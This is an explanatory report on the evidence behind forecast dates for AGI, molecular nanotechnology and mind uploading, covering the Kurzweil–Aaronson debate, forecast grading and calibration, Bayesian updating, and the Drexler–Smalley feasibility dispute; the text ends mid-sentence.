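# The evidence behind timelines for AGI, molecular nanotechnology and mind uploading

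## The three technologies and the dates claimed for them

Artificial general intelligence would be a machine with the all-round mental competence of a skilled person. Molecular nanotechnology would manufacture objects by steering individual chemical reactions, and whole-brain emulation would be a working computer model of one particular brain. Researchers have described all three in some detail, but nobody has yet built any of them in full. Books setting out these ideas had been published by the end of the 1980s, and predicted arrival dates appeared with them or soon after. Those dates range from this decade to several centuries from now.

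A predicted date means little without a clear definition of the technology it refers to. Each of the three is closely related to existing technologies that newcomers can easily mistake for it.

### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Narrow AI does so only at specific tasks, such as reading electrocardiograms.

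The idea of AGI predates the term. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Mind Children*, the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years.

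Forecasters use different criteria for AGI, and sometimes one forecaster uses two. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil predicted that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that a judge could not tell their conversation from a person's. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has also said repeatedly that by 2029 an AI will do everything any human being can do. A machine could pass the Turing test and still be unable to run a laboratory or nurse a patient.

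### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is the engineer K. Eric Drexler's proposal to build products by guiding individual chemical reactions with programmable molecular machinery. Drexler presented the idea to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and made a technical case for it in *Nanosystems* (1992). According to notes of a conversation with Drexler from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2015), the first book tried to estimate the boundary between what seems likely to be possible in future and what does not. According to the same notes, readers sometimes mistake criticism of one book for criticism of the other.

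The end product would be a nanofactory, perhaps small enough to fit on a desk. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group of researchers, in 2000. Its *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a factory that would take in natural gas, propane or acetylene and make products from diamond and similarly stiff materials, with every atom in its planned place. The basic operation is mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking a chosen chemical bond by mechanically positioning the reacting parts. A tool approaches the workpiece, adds or removes one or a few atoms, withdraws and recharges, repeating this cycle many times to make one part. The factory would then have to fit the parts together under computer control. It would also have to run millions of assembly lines in parallel, because a single medical robot would contain billions of atoms and its makers would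 want billions of robots.

Most of what is now called nanotechnology falls outside this definition. Manufacturers make many useful materials with nanometre-scale structure by mixing or depositing vast numbers of molecules in bulk, without positioning any of them. Chemical vapour deposition, another bulk method, grows diamond from a gas and already produces large gemstones for around $100 a carat. The Nanofactory Collaboration says nobody needs molecular manufacturing for that. Drexler also rejects some of the grander versions of the concept. He told Open Philanthropy that it does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object, and he has called talk of literally building "atom by atom" a technically inaccurate popularisation.

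### Whole-brain emulation

Whole-brain emulation, the technical form of mind uploading, is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causal workings. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* describes an early proposal by Moravec, in which the patient stays awake while a robot surgeon works inside the skull with a manipulator that branches into billions of nanometre-scale fingers. The fingers monitor the exposed brain cells. Once the robot's computer has worked out what the cells are doing, it simulates their activity, and the surgeon removes the cells. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec allowed readers to treat such proposals as thought experiments, but he considered them real possibilities for the foreseeable future and a way for people to keep up with superintelligent machines.

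The standard modern definition comes from a roadmap that followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, proposed scanning a brain's structure in detail, turning the scan into a software model and running the model on suitable hardware. They drew a line between simulating a system and emulating it. Suppose the system has a state x, which changes from one moment to the next under a rule f and inputs I, and which produces outputs O through a function g:

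x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system with its own rule F simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Brains are probably chaotic, so no model would match a particular brain exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a looser test, that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise.

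On this definition, a chatbot that imitates a dead relative is not an emulation of the relative, even if its outputs are right, because it computes them by a rule that is not based on the relative's neurons. A brain scan is not an emulation either, because it records only part of x at one moment and does not contain f. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore class a complete scan, and even a full database of the brain's parts, as milestones toward emulation. The lowest level they count as emulation is a model that shows basic activity typical of the species, such as a sleeping or waking state. An "individual brain emulation", which would keep most of one brain's memories and skills, is two levels higher.

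*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and defines "whole brain" as at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The model must also follow an accurate connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them, and run at the timescale on which neurons fire.

### Kurzweil's joint forecast and Aaronson's reply

The three technologies have little in common as engineering problems. People discuss them together in large part because Kurzweil combined them in a single forecast in his 2005 book.

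Kurzweil's premise, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, is that the power of information technologies doubles about every year, which multiplies it by a thousand in ten years and a billion in thirty. In the questions and answers that accompany the book, he counted brain scanning among these technologies and expected information technology eventually to underlie everything of value. On this premise, supercomputers would reach 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a functional equivalent of the brain, around 2010, and the same power would cost about $1,000 by 2020. Sharper scans would yield effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and those models would help supply the software for human-level AI by the end of the decade.

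Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s as well. Billions of nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, could then scan a brain from inside its capillaries and collect the detail that uploading requires. He called the end of the 2030s a conservative projection for successful uploading. In his forecast, these advances lead to the "Singularity" of 2045, a transformation too rapid for unenhanced people to follow. Because the technologies depend on one another, a delay in one would delay others. If nanobots came late, for example, uploading would too.

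Kurzweil thought the overall progress of information technology was predictable, even though individual projects were not. He compared it to a gas, whose overall behaviour can be predicted very well from the laws of thermodynamics even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule.

In his reply, *The Singularity Is Far*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) conceded that superintelligent AI, molecular nanobots and uploaded brains were compatible with all known laws of physics and might come to pass if humans survived long enough. He doubted that they were near, whether that meant before 2045 or even before 2300. Kurzweil knew that every exponential curve eventually flattens, but unlike Aaronson, he expected current trends to continue more or less unabated until they met fundamental physical limits.

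Aaronson argued mainly from his own field, where theorists can often state a problem with perfect clarity but have no idea how far away the solution is, because they can't yet answer much easier questions that come first. He added that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way an unforeseen reason why it was the wrong goal. He had also worked in AI as a student, and he saw no support in the history of science for the idea that a field must either be failing or be on course to finish within a lifetime. Forced to guess, he put human-level AI many centuries or millennia away.

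In a comment under the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. Yudkowsky wrote that heavier-than-air flight had looked fifty years off or impossible both when it was a century off and when it was five years off. He also criticized Kurzweil's method, arguing that Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, could not be used to predict when an advance that depends on research breakthroughs would arrive. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, objected to treating the technologies together. He allowed that AI might conceivably take centuries of slow work, but he saw nanotechnology as the culmination of precision machining, whose endpoint the physicist Richard Feynman had glimpsed fifty years earlier.

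### Possibility, path and date

Kurzweil and Aaronson agreed about the physics and differed by centuries about the calendar. They could do so because a timeline contains three claims. One is that known physical law permits the technology. Another is that a workable path leads to it, a sequence of steps that people could carry out with present tools or with tools from earlier steps. The last is that they will get to the end of the path by the stated date. Anything that does arrive by a date was possible and had a path, so the probabilities multiply:

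P(arrives by t) = P(possible) × P(workable path, if possible) × P(finished by t, if there is a workable path)

A proof that a technology is possible sets the first factor to 1 but does not change the other two. Some forecasts are explicitly conditional on feasibility. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, found a significant chance that emulation will arrive before 2064 if it is feasible at all.

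Predicted dates for AGI differ widely even among people who don't rule it out. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson recalls saying in 2009 that he knew of no principle to rule out superhuman AI, but that it might plausibly take thousands of years. Kurzweil also accepted that it was possible, and predicted it for 2029. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, did not expect human-level AI by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) summarizes his argument that fast hardware is not enough, and that the software would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way of duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch.

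Drexler published his feasibility case for molecular nanotechnology in 1992, and the Nanofactory Collaboration suggested that complex medical nanorobots might be buildable "perhaps by the 2020s". Yet by the Collaboration's own account, the first known attempt to describe comprehensively one experimental route to a working nanofactory appeared only in 2025. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council found theoretical calculations of efficiency but no verifiable experimental results from which anyone could reliably predict whether such systems would work in manufacturing. It recommended doing the experiments.

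Emulation offers the most exact illustration. The argument for its possibility starts from the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a general-purpose computer can compute any function that a physical system computes. If brain activity is such a function, a computer can in principle reproduce it. Sandberg and Bostrom note at once that this does not make the computation feasible in practice. Feasibility depends on how much biological detail the model must include, which nobody knew. They estimated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain in real time at various levels of detail:

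| What the model must track | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing neurons and their connections | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical states within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

Every row relies on the same possibility argument, but the years span almost two centuries. These dates are for hardware alone, and emulation would also require the ability to scan a brain and interpret the scan. Most workshop participants expected one of the first three rows to suffice, and Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the second row is enough.

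### Early and late dates

Moravec's forty-year forecast for AGI, made in 1988, ends in 2028. Aaronson's estimate was far later, "centuries or millennia," but he has since said he was wrong not to take a much earlier arrival more seriously. For molecular nanotechnology, the early date used here is Kurzweil's 2020s. The late date comes from Aaronson, who doubted that Kurzweil's forecast, which includes nanobots, would come true by 2300.

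Kurzweil gives the early date for emulation, the end of the 2030s. The neuroscientist Kenneth Miller is at the late end. According to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, he does not reject uploading in principle but thinks "absolute" duplication of an individual mind will be out of reach for hundreds of years. The estimates differ partly because Kurzweil sets a much lower standard. He would accept an upload that a human judge could not tell from the original person.

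## What counts as evidence for a technical claim and for a date

Technical claims and dates need separate standards of evidence. Two of the three claims in a timeline, that the technology is possible and that there is a path to it, are technical. Engineers test such claims by calculating, building and repeating the work. The third claim, the date, is a forecast of what people will manage to do, and the usual way to judge a forecaster is by how their earlier forecasts turned out.

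### Six grades of technical evidence

Evidence for a technical claim falls roughly into six grades: a calculation, a simulation, a demonstration of one component, a replication of that result elsewhere, an integrated system, and production at a useful cost. The order is not strict, and AI researchers, for example, have often built things that worked before anyone could calculate why. But each grade rules out a kind of error that the others leave open.

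A calculation can show that a design is consistent with the physics the calculation includes. For instance, an engineer can work out whether a molecular arm would be stiff enough to hold its tip steady against thermal motion. A simulation can also show how many parts interact at once, and so reveal that a tool would react with the wrong atom. But it can't reveal failures caused by effects its model leaves out. A laboratory test of a real component includes those effects, so if the component works, none of them prevents it from working under the test conditions.

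One laboratory's success may come from a contaminated sample, a misread instrument or fraud. When a second group gets the same result with its own equipment, those explanations become much less likely.

Components that work separately can fail when combined, partly because errors accumulate. Suppose a machine needs 1,000 operations in a row to make a part, each operation succeeds 99% of the time, and one failure ruins the part. The chance of a good part is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A laboratory could truthfully report a 99% success rate and still be far from a working machine. Only a working integrated system rules out this problem, and only production at a useful cost shows that the system is economically practical.

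AGI and brain emulation are harder to place on this scale because both are software. A program that reproduces the recorded activity of a real neural circuit is already a component of what its makers want to build, so it belongs a grade higher than a simulated gear, which only predicts how a real gear would behave.

Aerospace engineers have long used a similar scale. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version in 1974, with seven levels that the agency did not formally define until 1989. NASA adopted the present nine levels in the 1990s. The table matches the six grades to the nearest NASA levels and to the requirements in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*.

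| Evidence | Nearest levels | What NASA requires |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 2 | A documented concept that addresses feasibility and benefit |
| Simulation | Part of 3 | Results that validate predictions of key parameters |
| One component shown | 3 to 5 | Tests that agree with the predictions, first in a laboratory, then in a relevant environment |
| Result replicated elsewhere | None | Nothing |
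| Integrated system | 6 to 9 | A prototype that deals with the critical problems of scale, and finally success in an actual mission |
| Production at useful cost | None | Nothing |

The match is approximate because level 2 requires less than a detailed calculation, and level 3 requires laboratory work as well as modelling. *Appendix VIII* from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) puts laboratory demonstrations at around level 4.

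The two empty rows matter more for the technologies in this report than for spacecraft. Level 1 requires a peer-reviewed publication, but reviewers do not normally repeat the experiment. Level 9 has no cost requirement. The space shuttle's fuel cells reached it by working in flight, and a space agency can accept a unit cost that would be too high for a consumer product. Anyone who promises cheap desktop nanofactories has to meet the cost standard too.

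A readiness level also applies to only one design. If an engineer proposes a major improvement to the shuttle's fuel cell, NASA puts the new idea at level 1 while the old cell stays at level 9. By the same rule, the maturity of bulk chemistry does not carry over to mechanosynthesis, and a good brain scanner does not make emulation a mature technology.

A technology's level also doesn't tell a forecaster how long it will take to reach the next level. The saw-toothed "chevrons" that quieten some jet engines went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, which a NASA manager called an "almost meteoric rise". Other technologies stay at a low level for decades.

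### Forecasts that someone can grade

A forecast needs resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. The annual State of AI Report, by the investor Nathan Benaich, closes with about ten predictions for the following year and grades the previous year's. According to State of AI Report (2026), every prediction should have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". In 2025, for example, Benaich predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from AI agents while spending on AI-agent advertising reached $5 billion. Agents made purchases over the next year, but Benaich could not establish that either figure had been reached, so he graded the prediction a miss.

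Whether a prediction counts as correct can depend on the criterion used to judge it. In 2016 the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this as missed because the number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. The headcount is a fair test of Hinton's advice about training, but it can't settle his technical claim, which was about how well the software would read scans.

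Even an event that sounds concrete can turn out to be vague. In January 2026 the blogger behind Planned Obsolescence predicted that AIs would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. A series of AI-proved theorems then seemed to refute the prediction, but the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) admits that the case was more ambiguous.

The State of AI Report broke its own rule with its prediction about AGI. The edition of 8 October 2026 made nine predictions for the next year, which State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists in full. Eight describe an event, such as Visa or Mastercard issuing a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. The ninth is just "AGI 2027." The launch essay, Benaich (2026), in *State of AI Report 2026*, explains three of the nine, but not this one.

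Nobody can grade the forecast as it stands. The year before, Benaich (2025), in *2025年人工智能现状报告*, a Chinese repost of the 2025 edition, had defined AGI as machines that could match the full range of human cognitive ability across all economically valuable tasks. That definition would help only a little, because it doesn't specify which humans, at what cost, or who decides. The deadline is also unclear, even though State of AI Report holds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Benaich plans to assess the predictions in 2027, and the last two editions came out in early October, so the forecast might run until the next edition or until the end of December.

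The missing definition matters partly because people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner notes that serious people have announced its arrival three times, in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. Toner attributes this disagreement to AI abilities now being so uneven that a system could meet one definition long before another.

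Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on how to grade the forecast, contrasts it with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. People could still disagree about particular jobs, but a majority of the panel decides whether AI has met the definition. Lee also considers Benaich's side. Any definition partly fixes the date, since a strict one pushes it back and a loose one may put it in the past, so leaving the word undefined could count as honest. But a forecaster who worries about this can give a separate date for each definition, which lets readers check them all.

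Intermediate predictions also help, because they can be graded before the final date. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, included figures for the intervening years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from the same group, reports that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

### Calibration and the Brier score

If someone gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030 and it arrives in 2029, the forecast may still have been reasonable, because events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Testing a forecaster's probabilities requires many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 10% of the events they give a 10% chance happen, about 70% of those they give a 70% chance happen, and so on.

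The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures accuracy in a single number. For N forecasts, with p the probability given and o the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), it is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (p − o)²

A lower average squared error means a better score. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens, 60% to one that doesn't, and 20% to another that doesn't. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, which average about 0.14. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

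A list of hits and misses isn't enough to judge a forecaster. Of 69 State of AI predictions since 2018, Benaich has graded 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a hit rate of 48% if the partly right ones count as misses. Whether that is good depends on how confident the predictions were, and they came without probabilities. A forecaster who had given every prediction a 48% chance would have been perfectly calibrated overall, with a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). One who had given each of them a 90% chance would have scored 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 earned by giving each a 50% chance.

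Good calibration can also be too easy to achieve. State of AI Report notes that most of its predictions concern unusual events, and that someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well without providing useful information. Forecasters' scores are therefore comparable only if they answered the same questions.

Squared error distinguishes poorly between probabilities near 0 or 1, where many claims about AGI, nanotechnology and uploading lie. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their squared errors are 0.980 and 0.998, although the second thought it ten times less likely. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same problem where analysts had fitted curves to AI researchers' answers by minimising squared error. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance by a certain year,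 but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski recommends a logarithmic measure of error instead. Under a logarithmic score, the penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as the forecaster's confidence approaches certainty.

None of this can yet be applied to AGI itself. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) suggested a partial substitute. The AI researchers it surveyed also predicted dates for many smaller milestones, most of them within ten years, and the outcomes would show which experts were reliable. This test would be useful, but a good record over ten years may not carry over to a forecast for 2060.

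### How far an observation should move a belief

Scores come after the event. Before it, people have to decide how much a new result, say the demonstration of a component, should change their confidence. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

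The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives a claim a 2% probability, which is odds of 1 to 49, and a laboratory then reports a success. If the chance of such a report was 60% if the claim were true and 20% if it were false, the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 49, a probability of 3/52 or about 6%, so the claim is still probably false.

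The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. More precisely, a claim with a very low starting probability requires evidence with a very high likelihood ratio. The table shows how high the ratio must be.

| Starting probability | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 9 |
| 10% | 9 | 81 |
| 2% | 49 | 441 |
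| 0.01% | 9,999 | 89,991 |

Evidence can be extraordinary in this sense without looking impressive. A routine measurement can have a likelihood ratio in the hundreds if almost nothing but the truth of the claim would explain it. An animation of a nanofactory has a ratio close to 1, because an artist could make it whether or not the machine would work.

Several modest results can add up to strong evidence, because the likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply. Four independent reports with a ratio of 3 each have a joint ratio of 81, enough to raise the 2% claim to 62%. Independence is hard to establish, however. Four papers that rely on the same simulation software may share one mistake, in which case they count for little more than one paper. Replication in another laboratory therefore deserves its own grade.

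Failure to demonstrate a claim also counts as evidence. Suppose a claim has a 50% probability, and a successful demonstration by now would have had a 60% chance if the claim were true and no chance if it were false. The absence of a demonstration then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, which lowers the claim's probability to 29%.

### Reference classes

Bayes' rule requires a starting probability, here 2%, which forecasters usually take from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. If 2 of 100 comparable proposals had become working products within twenty years, 2% would be a sensible place to start. Most of the disagreement is over which proposals count as comparable.

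*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares AI experts' forecasts with two other cases. In politics, a long-running study found that experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. In computer hardware, genomics and solar energy, long-run progress in research and development has been impressively regular, even though individual breakthroughs were unpredictable. Readers who start from the political case will discount the AI experts' dates, but those who start from the record of technical progress may take them seriously.

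Kurzweil and Aaronson disagreed partly over which class AI belongs to. Kurzweil classed it with other information technologies, Aaronson with the open problems of theoretical computer science, and Yudkowsky with the aeroplane. Each picked a class that he knew well or that matched the feature of the problem he thought most important, and they could not have used statistics to determine which feature that was. Choosing a class also involves a trade-off between the number of cases and their similarity to the one being predicted. "All technologies that somebody has predicted" contains many cases, but few are much like brain emulation. "Complete emulations of a nervous system" is a much closer match but contains hardly any cases.

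A track record can mislead when one label covers very different predictions. Benaich files "AGI 2027" under research, and his research predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 63%, with half credit for partial hits. That doesn't mean AGI has a 63% chance of arriving in 2027, because the earlier predictions were about matters such as whether one kind of neural network would spread from language to images. Examples chosen because they succeeded can mislead too. NASA chose the chevron because it had made it onto aircraft, so the seven years it took are a poor guide to how long a new idea will take or whether it will be adopted at all.

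Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AGI. Differing definitions explain some of this, but substantial disagreement remains when the definition is held constant. Combining the forecasts adds a further difficulty, because the result depends on how they are averaged. In an example from Adamczewski, one pair of forecasters gives an event probabilities of 1% and 10%, and another pair gives it 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary averages are almost equal, at 5.5% and 5.05%. Averaging the odds geometrically, by multiplying them and taking the square root, gives 3.2% and 1.0%. The geometric method makes sense only if one believes that the forecaster who gave 0.1% had good reason to be so sure.

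### When expert judgement deserves trust

Because so much depends on judgement, it matters whose judgement is reliable. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala draw on work by the psychologist James Shanteau and consider what kind of task the expert faces. Experts tend to perform better when they get quick feedback, can break the problem into parts, and face the same kind of task repeatedly. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and does this hundreds of times a year.

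Someone who predicts the arrival of AGI gets no feedback for years, and the event happens only once. Before looking at any data, Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there were strong theoretical grounds to expect such predictions to be poor. They then checked 95 past predictions. The research group AI Impacts later reported a mistake in this check, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, but the theoretical argument doesn't depend on the check. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), added that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than unaided judgement.

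The wording of a question can greatly change experts' answers about dates, which is one sign that they lack a firm basis for those dates. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Adamczewski reanalysed, one group estimated the number of years until there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 20 years. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen within 20 years, and their median answer was 30%.

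The same people may be much better at predicting the near future. AI researchers find out within months whether a new model passes a test. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had predicted the previous 18 months of progress better than superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments), although both groups underestimated how fast it would be.

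Dividing a distant forecast into parts can bring some of them within reach of this kind of expertise. Sandberg and Bostrom divided emulation into scanning, interpretation and computing power. A microscopist can give an informed opinion on scanning speeds, and a chip designer on the cost of computation. The forecaster still has to combine the parts, and the date will be wrong if the list leaves out a step.

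## Arguments that the technologies are physically possible

Showing that a technology is impossible is hard because it requires ruling out every design, while a single workable design is enough to show that it is possible. Most objections to these technologies are narrower and concern a step in a particular design that might fail.

Brains have general intelligence and living cells contain molecular machines, which is evidence that AGI and molecular nanotechnology are physically possible. Mind uploading lacks a similar natural example, because no known process has copied a working brain into another medium.

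### Exploratory engineering

Drexler's MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), was the basis for *Nanosystems*, which he published a year later. He calls his method exploratory engineering. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he compares it to conceptual design, the first phase of an ordinary engineering project. The exploratory engineer, however, wants to know what future tools could make and does not intend to build anything yet.

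Drexler's example is the rocket. In the early 20th century nobody had the metalworking skills to build a large space vehicle, but the physics of propulsion was well understood. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published his analysis of spaceflight in 1903. It rests on an equation for the speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(full mass / empty mass)

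To reach orbit, a rocket must add about 9.4 km/s of speed, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s, so the rocket must weigh about eight times as much full as empty. An engineer could then ask whether known metals were strong and light enough for the tanks, long before any factory could build the tanks.

This method gives a lower bound on what is achievable, so the engineer can choose pessimistic figures throughout. Drexler does this when he estimates a nanofactory's speed in notes quoted in GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015). Molecular parts spaced 1 nanometre apart and moving at 10 cm per second would pass a given point 100 million times a second. Drexler cuts this rate by a factor of 100 to allow for the rest of the factory's work. He still finds that a factory could make enough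 parts for another metre-sized factory in about 1,000 seconds, given enough power and cooling.

Margins like these protect against errors in estimated quantities, but not against anything the analysis left out. A factor of 100 is enough if a reaction runs fifty times slower than expected, but it doesn't help if the reaction yields the wrong product.

Drexler's case for nanofactories needs at least four premises:

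1. Molecular machines can build complex products to an exact atomic plan.
2. A machine can hold a molecule accurately enough in spite of thermal motion.
3. Molecules that a machine brings together will react as planned.
4. The machine's own parts will keep their shape and run without jamming, overheating or becoming contaminated.

### The ribosome as a precedent

Biology provides evidence that molecular machines can build to an atomic plan. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in cells, join amino acids one at a time, following instructions copied from DNA. They make only about one mistake per 1,000 to 10,000 amino acids.

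In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), the physicist Richard Jones restates the inference Drexler drew from this, that engineers ought to do much better than biology. Biology has to work with soft materials such as proteins and fats, and with whatever designs evolution happened to find, while engineers can choose stiffer materials and plan ahead.

Jones agrees that the ribosome proves some kind of programmable molecular manufacturing is possible, but he doesn't accept the inference from cells to a dry factory of diamond gears. He thinks cells do so well at this scale because their machines are soft. Their parts change shape easily, and the constant jostling of surrounding molecules moves materials around for them. A diamond factory would have to suppress that motion, so the ribosome is much weaker evidence for it, and Drexler relies on calculation to argue that it is possible.

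### Holding a molecule in place

Everything at room temperature vibrates, including the arm that would carry a molecule to its place. To estimate how far the tip strays, treat it as a mass on a spring of stiffness k_s. A displacement x stores an energy of ½k_s x². Classical physics gives each such spring an average thermal energy of ½k_BT, where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Equating the two gives the typical error along one axis:

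root-mean-square error = √(k_BT / k_s)

At 300 K, roughly room temperature, and a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the error is about 0.02 nm. A bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nm long, so the tip normally stays within a small fraction of a bond length of its target. This is consistent with Drexler's claim in *Nanosystems* that machines could position reactive molecules to about 0.1 nm.

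How often the tip strays too far depends very strongly on stiffness. Suppose, for illustration, that an operation fails whenever the tip is more than half a bond length (0.075 nm) off along one axis. The errors follow a bell curve, which gives these failure rates:

| Stiffness (N/m) | Typical error at 300 K | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 nm | 24% |
| 5 | 0.029 nm | 1 in 110 |
| 10 | 0.020 nm | 1 in 4,400 |
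| 20 | 0.014 nm | 1 in 5 million |

A part that needs 1,000 successful operations in a row would come out right about 80% of the time at a stiffness of 10 N/m, and almost always at 20 N/m. This is why Drexler favours diamond and similarly stiff materials. Cooling also helps, but going from 300 K to 78 K only halves the typical error.

In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a 2005 post on his blog Soft Machines, Jones agrees that *Nanosystems* sets out the right framework for thermal noise. But he objects that Drexler applies it only to the tip of a molecular positioner, leaving out the rest of the machine. Keeping the tip's error below the width of an atom is necessary but not obviously enough. Jones adds that computer simulations of such machines hold the structure at fixed points, whereas real mountings would wobble as much as the moving parts.

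In the spring model, putting an arm with a stiffness of 10 N/m on an equally stiff mounting reduces the combined stiffness to 5 N/m and makes failures about forty times as common. A designer could respond with a bulkier mounting, so the objection makes the machine harder to design but does not show that no design could work. Jones asked for simulations of fairly complex machines in which the mountings vibrate too.

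### Smalley's fat and sticky fingers

Even a perfectly steady tip is useless if the molecules it brings together react in the wrong way. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon cages called fullerenes, believed that they would, and gave two reasons in a 2001 *Scientific American* article. The "fat fingers" objection is that controlling a reaction would take a separate finger for each of the several atoms involved, and fingers made of atoms would not fit in such a small space. The "sticky fingers" objection is that an atom bound firmly enough for the tool to carry might not come off at the destination.

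Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced four letters between Smalley and Drexler in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler opened by denying that his machines had fingers. He had proposed to position reactive molecules, not to manipulate single atoms. While two molecules react, most of their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and need nothing else to hold them. Enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without fingers.

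An illustration beside the letters shows how Drexler's tool would release its load. The tool carries a highly reactive carbon group and pushes it into a strained double bond on the workpiece. It then twists by 90 degrees, which weakens a double bond by breaking one half of it. Pulling the tool away breaks the other half and leaves carbon behind.

Smalley replied that a machine using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but only in water, so it could never make a silicon crystal, steel or most of the other materials on which modern technology depends. He asked Drexler what enzyme-like chemistry he had in mind that didn't need water. Smalley overstated the limitation, because chemists had known since the 1980s that many enzymes work in organic solvents containing very little water. But enzymes still need a particular chemical environment, so it was fair to ask what would replace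 it.

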